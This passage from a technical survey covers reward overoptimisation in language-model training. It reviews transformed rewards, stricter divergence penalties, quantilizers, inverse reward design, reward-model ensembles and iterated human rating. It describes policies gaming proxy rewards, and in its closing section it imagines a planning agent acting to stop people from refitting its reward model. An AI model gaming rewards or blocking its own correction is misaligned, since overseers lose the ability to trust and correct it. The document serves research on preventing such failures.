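The transformation also helps when developers add several rewards together. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has chances of 99% and 45%. Their raw scores add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores, which are logarithms, is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the balanced answer's product is 1.8 times as large. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero,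 Nagpal and colleagues (2025) developed this use by transforming only the harmlessness reward, doubling its slope below a threshold and making it logarithmic above. Leaving out ties, the resulting model beat one trained on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. This is stronger evidence that the transformation helps balance two goals than that it resists false peaks, since a logarithm has no upper limit.

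Fu and colleagues compared several transformations. Their method uses the sigmoid without the logarithm, so the reward is the predicted probability that the answer beats a reference answer. They trained a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters for one pass through the data, and another language model compared its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates in the table are corrected for length, and 50% would mean no change.

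| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The ceiling in the clipping experiment moved, so the result is weaker evidence against ceilings than it looks. As the policy's scores rose, so did their running mean, which allowed still higher scores to count. Answers more than tripled in length. When the researchers used a fixed ceiling, lower ceilings reduced the damage, as did raising lambda from 0.01 to 0.1.

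Some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from an effectively stronger penalty. A sigmoid's slope is never more than a quarter, so it shrinks every difference in score at least fourfold, which makes the penalty at the same lambda at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues also attribute the advantage to more stable training, because their algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict reward, and very large rewards are hard to predict. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic, and a Qwen3 model showed no collapse even with raw scores.

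They acknowledge that the sigmoid did little to improve peak performance, measured by the best version of the policy saved during training. But it kept the policy near its peak for longer, which gave the developer more time to stop training. This is useful to someone who can't afford frequent human checks.

### Penalties stricter than KL

KL divergence averages logarithms, which grow slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to old probability itself:

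chi-squared = average over the new policy's answers of (new probability / old probability) − 1

In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell from 0.6 nats to 0.00015 as the outcomes became more extreme. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in all three cases, so a policy can no longer reduce its penalty by seeking more extreme outcomes.

The measure suits the problem because it limits how much the reward model's error can grow. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

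policy's average error ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) × average squared error on the starting policy's answers)

The first factor, 1 + chi-squared, is the same coverage figure that limits any method of choosing among a model's answers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to argue that KL is too weak a penalty. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty can let an answer become up to about exp(R/lambda) times more likely, while their penalty, which adds chi-squared to KL, limits the increase to a factor of about 1 + R/lambda. With R = 10 and lambda = 1, the limit is about 22,000 for KL alone and 11 for their penalty.

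They build the penalty into DPO by changing one line, replacing the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities with the logarithm plus the ratio itself. They prove that with enough comparisons the result is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They assume that the starting policy generated the compared answers, so the proof doesn't apply to projects like the one by Wang and colleagues, where another model generated them.

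*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guarantee for agents that act over many steps. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure both rewards in their own standard deviations. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared)) / c

Here chi-squared compares how often each policy takes each action in each situation. With c at 0.9 and chi-squared at 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. With chi-squared at 100, the proxy must rise by 4.4 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. In a traffic simulation, for example, the policy that exploited the proxy made cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the penalty would be very large. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated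 Proxies* (2026) restates the method with a penalty strength equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − c²), so a proxy with a lower c gets a stronger penalty.

Experiments also give some support to stricter penalties. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves their order. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of chi-squared, it rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared without this change to the scores, when the policy learned to attack an unmodified reward model with strings of tokens. But the researchers used the same lambda throughout, and the Rényi divergences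 they tested are never smaller than KL, so a larger lambda with the KL penalty might have achieved some of the same stability.

Stricter penalties also block real improvements. In the example at the start of this section, the answer that scores 12 makes up 0.1% of the starting policy's output. With lambda at 0.5, a KL penalty raises that share to 75%, while a chi-squared penalty raises it to only 0.5%. The chi-squared penalty works very well if the answer's true value is 2. But if its true value is 12, the KL-penalised policy gains 3 points over the starting policy and the chi-squared-penalised policy gains only 0.016.

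### Choosing at random from the top

A quantilizer limits the ratio directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which Jessica Taylor proposed as a safer alternative to maximising. Its motivating example is an agent told to win money on the stock market, which does so without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people ordinarily do, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks at random from the top share q. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), each action above the cut-off has its old probability divided by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The very weak KL penalty combined with a ceiling of 0.80 on proxy A was a quantilizer with q at 20%.

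The earlier limit on a policy's average error therefore applies, with 1/q as the largest ratio. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, where the pick is very likely safe even though nobody has checked each apple. It also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A language model's ordinary output is an obvious candidate for chatbots, but the choice is less clear for tasks nobody has done before.

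Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the method to reduce performance significantly, since it limits the agent's planning everywhere, and doubts that it would be worthwhile. The earlier example with 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar options gives an idea of the loss. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring option is worth about 1.1 on average. A random choice from the top 5% is worth about 1.6, so optimising less improves performance here. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% lowers the value to about 1.2, because unfamiliar options then make up most of the selection. But picking the highest-scoring familiar option is worth about 3.2. A quantilizer that draws from the top 5% gets only half of that because it treats a score of 3 the same way whether the reward model had plenty of data on similar options or none.

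## Can a reward model tell where it is ignorant?

An ordinary reward model returns a single number, with no indication of how much data supports it. Researchers have tried to add a measure of uncertainty based on how many different rewards would fit the same evidence, how much separately trained models disagree, and how unusual an input is.

### The reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe a designer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward gives lava an arbitrary value. If the shortest route on a new map crosses lava, a robot that follows the reward exactly as written will drive into it.

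They propose that the robot treat the reward as evidence about what Alice wanted. She chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. A reward that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and so would one that prized lava, so her choice says nothing about lava either way. They assume that

probability of choosing a proxy ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

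where b measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, which is a probability for each possible true reward after taking her choice into account. If lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 per square and all three were equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely, because no training map contains lava. A true reward that favoured grass becomes much less likely, because Alice's proxy would have done badly by it.

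If the robot maximises the average reward over this posterior, lava is worth 0 and the robot drives across, so the uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and choose the route whose worst reward under any of them is highest. Applying the worst case to each step separately worked better than applying it to the whole route. The whole-route version needs a single reward function that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, and a small sample may not include one.

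"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but Alice had designed its reward for maps without any. The second version tested the problem of linked features. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

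A harder version gave the robot no lava detector. Each square produced 50 numbers that varied around an average for its terrain. The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of target, dirt and grass, aiming for values of +1, +0.1 and −0.2. Planning for the worst case reduced the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, even though neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Both the literal and the cautious robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as one of the three known terrains, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

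The method can only infer rewards that the designers include among the candidates. In Lavaland, the candidates were weighted sums of features. If the features were the colour values of each square, probably no weighted sum would come close to the true reward, and the posterior would assign high probability to wrong conclusions.

### Worst compared with what?

The worst case also depends on the zero point of each reward function, which is usually arbitrary. Suppose one of two plausible reward functions gives route A a 5 and route B a 3, and the other gives A a 1 and B a 2.

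| Zero point | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | −2 | A |
| Route B | −1 | 0 | B |

The robot chooses whichever route serves as the reference, unless the other is better under every plausible reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several references. If the starting position is assigned zero reward, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In their tests, the best reference was the average behaviour that Alice's reward had produced in training, probably because the test maps still allowed similar routes.

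The choice of reference therefore determines what the agent does when in doubt. Staying still is a sensible default for a robot near lava but would be a poor one for a robot in the middle of a road.

### The cost of avoiding everything new

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unknown pot of gold as well as unknown lava. Worst-case planning ignores how likely each possibility is. If an unknown square is worth +10 with 99% probability and −10 otherwise, its average value is 9.8, but the robot avoids it because its worst case is −10.

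Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, calls this drawback "blindness to success". His robot plans cautiously while people answer questions about the new features it has encountered, so the caution can fade as the answers come in. Without information like this, the caution is permanent, because pessimism deliberately creates false troughs that ratings of the policy's own behaviour can't correct.

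A chatbot that already writes good answers loses little by avoiding strange ones, since most of those are bad, but a system built to find new drugs or proofs would lose much of its purpose if it did the same.

### Several reward models instead of one

Nobody can calculate a full posterior for a large neural network, so developers usually use an ensemble instead, which is a set of reward models fitted to the same task with different random choices. The models should agree where the data determine the score. Elsewhere their scores depend on those random choices, so disagreement is a warning that the score may be unreliable.

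*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance between models. Using the lowest score protects against overrating an answer as long as at least one model doesn't overrate it. If each model independently overrated a kind of bad answer 20% of the time, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time.

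They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the answers chosen by ensembles of 44-million-parameter models had final gold scores about 30% higher than those chosen by single models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Some of this gain arose because the single models were compared after their gold scores had peaked. With noisy labels, optimising the ensemble's average score still led to overoptimisation, but using either of the two cautious rules didn't.

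Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (lambda = 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised their average, but only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for variance. Without the variance penalty, the policy had evidently been moving towards answers that some members scored too highly.

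Five full reward models take a lot of computing resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three final layers and reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* used ten final layers, which have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. The whole model takes up about 9 gigabytes, compared with 90 for ten full models. However, because the final layers share a network, their scores can differ only in how they weigh its features. If the network represents a bad answer in the same way as a good one, each layer gives the two answers the same score.

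### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* compared ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in the later fitting. The researchers pretrained the same language model five times and made five reward models from each run. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five runs raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model fitted to the same human comparisons.

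With reinforcement learning, that judge's scores eventually fell for many of the single models and same-run ensembles. They fell for ensembles from different runs only when the members were the smallest size. But scores from a separate language model that had never seen the comparisons showed more overoptimisation than the fitted judge's scores did. This is a reason to discount the more optimistic results of Coste and colleagues, whose judge was the gold model that had labelled the training data.

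The researchers then looked for faults that no ensemble had prevented, and found five:

- A chatbot wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparisons were lists.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- The same summaries copied about twice as much text from the post.
- News summaries optimised for factual accuracy became very short.
- These news summaries also left out numbers.

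In each case, the individual members had the same preference as the ensemble. A short summary with no figures contains little that could be false, so every model that rewards accuracy is likely to favour it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, its independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' average reward. If the members share a bias, the average has it too, so adding members brings the policy closer to the one that is best for a biased reward.

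The straight line fitted to the four length ratings shows how ensemble members can agree on a large error. Suppose five developers each collect new ratings at the same four lengths and fit a line. If individual ratings scatter by one point, the lines' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.8 at 400 words and 3.4 at 1,000 words. The disagreement rightly grows with length, but the predictions at 1,000 words average 21.5 when the true rating is 2, and the lowest of the five would typically be about 17.6. An ensemble made of a line, a quadratic and a flat curve would predict 21.5, −6 and 9 at that length, which shows much more clearly how little the ratings tell us about long answers.

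Ensemble members may also agree on unfamiliar inputs if their predictions drift towards the same average, as those of some image models do. Their disagreement may then shrink on the inputs least like their training data.

Comparison data only determine the difference between two responses' scores, so the zero point can differ between ensemble members and from prompt to prompt. The members' scores then aren't comparable, and taking the lowest of the five is meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* addressed this by adding a term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

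### One formula for averaging and pessimism

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ways of combining an ensemble are versions of one rule. They treat the reward for an answer as a random quantity r and imagine an adversary who can replace its distribution with a worse one. The adversary pays lambda times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The best the policy can count on is then

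effective reward = −lambda × log E[exp(−r / lambda)]

where E is the average over the original distribution. If r is normally distributed, this simplifies to

effective reward = mean − variance / (2 × lambda)

With lambda at 1, an answer with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4 has an effective reward of 9 − 16/2 = 1. An answer with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 has an effective reward of 4.5, so the system ranks it higher.

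When lambda is very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary from changing it much, and the effective reward is close to the mean. When lambda is close to zero, changes are barely penalised, and the effective reward is close to the lowest value in the distribution. For example, if eight members of an ensemble give an answer 8 and two give it 0, the effective reward is close to 6.4 when lambda is very large and close to 0 when lambda is close to zero.

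| Lambda | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance / (2 × lambda) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| 10 | 5.81 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −44.8 |

The members' mean score is 6.4 and their lowest is 0. At a lambda of 0.1, the simplified rule gives a score far below any member's prediction. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the simplified rule for small ensembles, because five members are too few to estimate the shape of a distribution. Even a variance estimated from five members is typically off by about 71%.

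The formula also reduces the pot-of-gold problem. The square worth +10 with 99% probability and −10 otherwise has an effective reward of −5.4 when lambda is 1, but 9.4 when lambda is 10.

Choosing lambda is therefore the difficult part. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for lambda as for the KL penalty on the policy, which leaves one fewer setting to tune. But developers often set that penalty very low. At the value of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a standard deviation of one point would lower an answer's score by 100 points. Hahami and colleagues note that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal.

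In the earlier example with 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar options, the best-looking unfamiliar option scores about 5.6 with an error of 2, and the best-looking familiar one scores about 3.3 with an error of 0.2. With lambda at 1, the effective rewards are 3.6 and 3.3, so the system still wrongly picks the unfamiliar option. With lambda at 0.5, they are 1.6 and 3.3, so it picks the familiar option, whose true reward is about 3.2.

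Uncertainty can also raise a reward. From a different starting point, Hahami and colleagues derive the formula with the opposite sign, so a normally distributed reward is worth its mean plus variance / (2 × lambda). Adding the variance suits exploration. The argument for subtracting it is that optimisation selects for overestimates, so among high scores, the uncertain ones are more likely to be too high.

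### Penalising unusual answers

An ensemble can miss an error that all its members share. Another warning sign is how unusual an answer is, regardless of how the models score it. *From Curiosity to Caution* measures this for best-of-n with a method from robot exploration, where a program gets extra reward for situations it can't predict well. The paper reverses the sign of that reward, so unusual answers are penalised.

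One method trains a second, smaller network to predict the numbers that an inner layer of the reward model produces for an answer. This network was trained on a language model's ordinary answers to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. It predicts well on answers like these and badly on others, so its squared error measures how unusual an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

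The researchers tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on new GSM8K problems, on harder mathematics (MATH-500), and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. They did not retrain the second network for the harder tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
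| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On familiar problems, combining the reward model's scores with the penalty worked best and removed most of the decline. On both unfamiliar sets, the penalty still helped, but the system did better when it ignored the reward model's scores and chose the most ordinary-looking answer.

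That result suggests the penalty is partly a rough measure of quality, since a measure of uncertainty alone shouldn't be a good way to choose answers. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Typical answers to these problems tend to follow the instructions, so favouring them helps here. It might not help in a task where the typical answer is mediocre.

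Larger versions of the second network predicted the reward model's inner layer about twice as accurately but led to slightly worse choices, apparently because they also predicted it well for strange answers. The choice of what to predict mattered more. With a randomly initialised network as the target instead of the inner layer, accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

The penalty measures distance from the language model's usual answers, which stand in for the answers that people rated. It therefore shares a weakness of the KL penalty, since the two sets of answers can be very different.

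### Can a cautious start make things worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that caution at one stage of training increased reward hacking at the next. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a public set of comparisons, setting the penalty lambda to 0.31, 1.0 or 2.38. A higher value keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy further on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

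Their measure of damage divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward, and sums the difference over the steps where it is positive. The damage was 31.1 for the least cautious policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious. The average disagreement between the reward models also rose with caution, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

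Sahoo and colleagues propose that a strong penalty concentrates the policy on a narrow range of answers about which the reward models disagree, and that further training exploits this disagreement. Their experiments give this explanation little support. The starting policies' entropy, which measures how varied their word choices are, was nearly the same in all three cases, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly during further training. The paper also states that entropy falls as lambda rises, but the derivation in its appendix gives the opposite result.

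The damage figures are also fragile. The difference was negative for most of training, which means that accuracy had grown by a larger factor than the proxy reward. For the least cautious policy it fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that the starting accuracy in the formula was close to zero. In that case, almost any correct answer would make the damage for that step zero. The second stage also used a stronger penalty for the policies that had started with a penalty, so the policies differed in more than their starting points. With only three settings, a perfect increasing order would occur by chance one time in six.

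The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cautious training backfires. However, the reward models disagreed more about the most cautious policy's answers than about the other policies' answers, even though the cautious policy's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. A developer therefore can't infer that reward models agree about an answer because it is close to their training data, or the reverse.

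### When disagreement tracks error

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces an agent's reward where members of an ensemble disagree or where simulated raters do, and reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in grid worlds and simulated robots. The method explicitly assumes that the error in the reward is never larger, on average, than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. If that holds, a large enough penalty for disagreement must work, but shared errors break the assumption.

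Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly which part of the error disagreement can reveal. They split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

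The shared error doesn't appear in the second line. If five members have a shared error with variance 4 and individual errors with variance 0.25, their typical disagreement is 0.45 points, and their average score is typically off by 2.0. If they instead have no shared error and individual errors with variance 4, their typical disagreement is 1.8 points, but their average is typically off by only 0.9. The second ensemble is more than twice as accurate, even though its disagreement makes it look four times as uncertain.

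No analysis of an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error that all its members share. The scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by that amount. Detecting a shared error therefore requires a measurement from outside the ensemble. A stronger judge can provide one, but random noise in its scores can't be distinguished from a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measurements with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, make it possible to tell the two apart.

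Disagreement should therefore work best when the errors come from chance, such as random initial weights or a small sample of noisy ratings. In the example with five straight lines, if the system subtracts variance / (2 × lambda) from the lines' average prediction, it still writes 1,000 words when lambda is 1, but it writes 350 words, a good length, when lambda is 0.1. The disagreement greatly understates the error at 1,000 words, but it is larger there than elsewhere, so a heavy enough penalty stops the system from choosing that length.

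If each developer collects 100 ratings instead of one at each of the four lengths, the variance between the lines falls to a hundredth of what it was, and with lambda still at 0.1 the system goes back to writing 1,000 words. The extra ratings bring the lines closer together without making their predictions for long answers more accurate. For the same reason, an ensemble may be most misleading when it is fitted to a very large dataset of one kind.

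Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language models by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which answers people would rate worked no better than choosing them at random. The ensemble's members all shared one pretrained model, which *Helping or Herding?* suggests was a large part of the problem.

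A measure of unusualness catches some of the cases that disagreement misses, since an answer can be unusual even if every reward model scores it highly. But both methods would probably miss the chatbot's lists. About 8% of the rated answers were lists, so a single list is not unusual, and all the reward models gave lists higher scores. The problem was that the policy wrote lists too often, which no measure can detect by assessing one answer at a time.

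## What can new ratings and better specification repair?

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, but a person who sees the resulting behaviour often can. Many developers therefore optimise the policy, collect ratings of what it now does, refit the reward model with those ratings included, and repeat the cycle.

In the length example, the straight line fitted to the four ratings gives its highest score to 1,000-word answers, so the chatbot writes them, and raters give them a 2. If the developer adds this one rating to the original four and fits a quadratic, the false peak disappears. The new curve peaks at about 530 words and predicts a rating of 2.0 at 1,000.

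If the developer fits another straight line instead, it slopes downwards, and its highest score goes to an answer with no words. If raters then give the empty answer a 0, the next line slopes slightly upwards, and the chatbot goes back to writing 1,000 words. A straight line always has its highest score at one end, so no further ratings will lead the chatbot to write answers of about 400 words.

The loop is therefore much better at filling gaps in the data than at making up for a reward model that is too simple. Ackermann and colleagues argue that fresh ratings at least make the reward model fit well on the current policy's answers, whereas more ratings of the first policy's answers may not.

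### Rating, refitting and starting again

In a 2022 project at Anthropic, Yuntao Bai and colleagues retrained their models about once a week on new comparisons, because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring answers and its training data contained few of them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trace this practice to that project in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

Wolf and colleagues measured how much the loop helps by running four rounds of it with a small language model and a gold reward model in place of raters. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from the original model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which fits the formula for k rounds of retraining,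 where each extra round adds less. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round.

Fitting each new reward model to the ratings from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since by the fourth round the pooled data were four times as large as the latest batch. But reward models fitted only to the latest batch also prevented the collapse, so fresh ratings helped even without a larger dataset.

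The most reliable starting point for the policy in each round was the original model, although restarting there discards the previous round's training. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They think the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. Blending old and new weights worked better but didn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. A developer who keeps training the same policy therefore needs to detect overoptimisation early, because a corrected reward model may not undo it.

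Restarting also requires the reward model to be right about the original model's answers as well as the latest ones. Pooled ratings cover both. The need to cover both is consistent with McKinney and colleagues' finding that reward models fitted mostly to skilled running guided beginners poorly.

### What the loop costs

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two answers for each prompt. Instead of human raters, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and fitted to real human choices.

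The periodic version collects 25,600 choices at a time, then retrains both models from their starting points on all the choices so far. Using 200,000 choices this way takes about eight complete trainings, and the reward models process about 4.5 times as many comparisons as they would in a single fit. Shorter periods give better results but require more trainings. The online version avoids repeated full trainings by making a small update to both models after every 64 choices.

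In earlier online methods, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed even though the ratings were always recent, so fresh ratings alone don't make training stable. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small change to the training signal. Normally, an answer with a predicted 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3, so the two cancel. They added a small positive number to both, so that training slightly raises the probability of the sampled answers overall.

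The best version combined online updates with a method for choosing which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The researchers project that a million choices with this version would match a billion with ordinary training. This projection extends the curve for ordinary training to 5,000 times as many choices as they collected, so it should be treated with caution. The simulated rater also judged the final policies, so the experiment couldn't detect faults that people would notice but the rater would miss.

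Some methods update the reward model during training without collecting new human ratings. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) samples a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy and uses the contrasts between them to adjust the reward model. These methods may help a reward model keep up with a changing policy, but they add no new human judgement. For example, refitting the straight line to its own scores for a thousand more long answers would still produce a straight line that favoured 1,000 words.

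### Choosing what to ask

A reward model learns little from most pairs of answers. Asghari and colleagues have the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts which answer in each pair the rater would prefer, and the rater sees the pair on which those predictions vary most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

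This result is more encouraging than that of Gleave and Irving's earlier study, in which using disagreement to choose which responses to rate was no better than choosing at random. The ensemble members shared one pretrained model in both studies, so sharing a model can't fully explain the earlier failure. Choosing by disagreement still misses errors that all the members share, such as the preference for lists, so a developer also needs other ways to choose.

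In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) present ReQueST, a method that lets people rate behaviour before the agent produces it. ReQueST learns a simulator from recordings, then searches in four ways for simulated clips worth rating. Raters mark each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble learns to predict the marks.

| What the search maximises | What it can uncover |
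|---|---|
| Disagreement within the ensemble | Behaviour whose reward the ratings leave open |
| Predicted reward | False peaks |
| Low predicted reward | Unsafe behaviour missing from the data, and false troughs |
| Distance from all rated clips | Errors on unfamiliar behaviour, even where the ensemble agrees |

The last two rows matter because ratings of the policy's own behaviour seldom correct a false trough. Reddy and colleagues wanted low-scoring clips mainly as examples of danger, but a rater who marked one as good would also correct a false trough.

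In the navigation task used to test ReQueST, an agent has to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. It starts beside the goal in training and beside the trap in the test. With methods that collected ratings of the agent's real movements, the reward models recognised none of the unsafe positions and wrongly extrapolated that moving past the goal towards the trap was good. The agents trained with these methods failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap.

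The task favoured ReQueST because the researchers designed it so that useful clips had to show places the agent would rarely reach from its starting point. Programs supplied the ratings, and the recordings used to learn the simulator came from random movement, which could be dangerous on a real machine. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead learned the simulator from safe recordings of people and collected the ratings from human contractors. In a three-dimensional object-collecting task, their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

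Hypothetical clips also have to make sense to the people who rate them. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when every clip obeyed the simulator's physics. But in the navigation task, clips had to violate the physics, because otherwise they would rarely have shown the trap. The most informative clip can be one that raters can't interpret, so developers have to give up some information to get clips that raters can judge.

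### When the correction comes too late

In the ordinary loop, people can correct the policy only after it has behaved badly at least once, which is too late if a single action does irreparable damage.

An agent that plans makes this more likely. A system that learns only by trial and error usually approaches a false peak gradually, so raters see some of the steps. A planner can use its model of the world to compare untried actions, find one with a very high predicted reward and carry it out immediately. Even perfect raters would not prevent this if their time was too expensive to check every outcome in advance. The planner might also predict that people will refit the reward model once they see the result. Its present plans would score worse under the refitted model, so a plan that stops people from refitting could get a higher score.

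Image classifiers suggest how strange such an outcome might be. Researchers sometimes adjust an image to maximise a classifier's score for "dog". The result may have something like a Dalmatian's spots, but it isn't a picture of a dog. Images that look like nothing in particular vastly outnumber photographs, and some of them score higher than any photograph of a real dog. The nonsense that outscored GPT-5's answers is a similar case in text.

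Better reward models may be robust enough by default, but they would have to be reliable for everything the planner can evaluate. This is a much stricter standard than staying accurate under small changes to familiar inputs. They wouldn't have to be perfect, because the outcome with the highest predicted reward might be odd and still very good.

Another reply is to penalise outcomes unlike anything seen before. Recognising that an outcome is strange is easier than judging how good it is. But the planner would then search for outcomes that fool both the novelty detector and the reward model, and a strong penalty would give it a reason to prevent unfamiliar changes that people want. Worst-case planning over several rewards has the same drawback. Keeping the agent close to trusted actions can be safe if the trusted set is narrow enough, but a very narrow set leaves the agent little to do.

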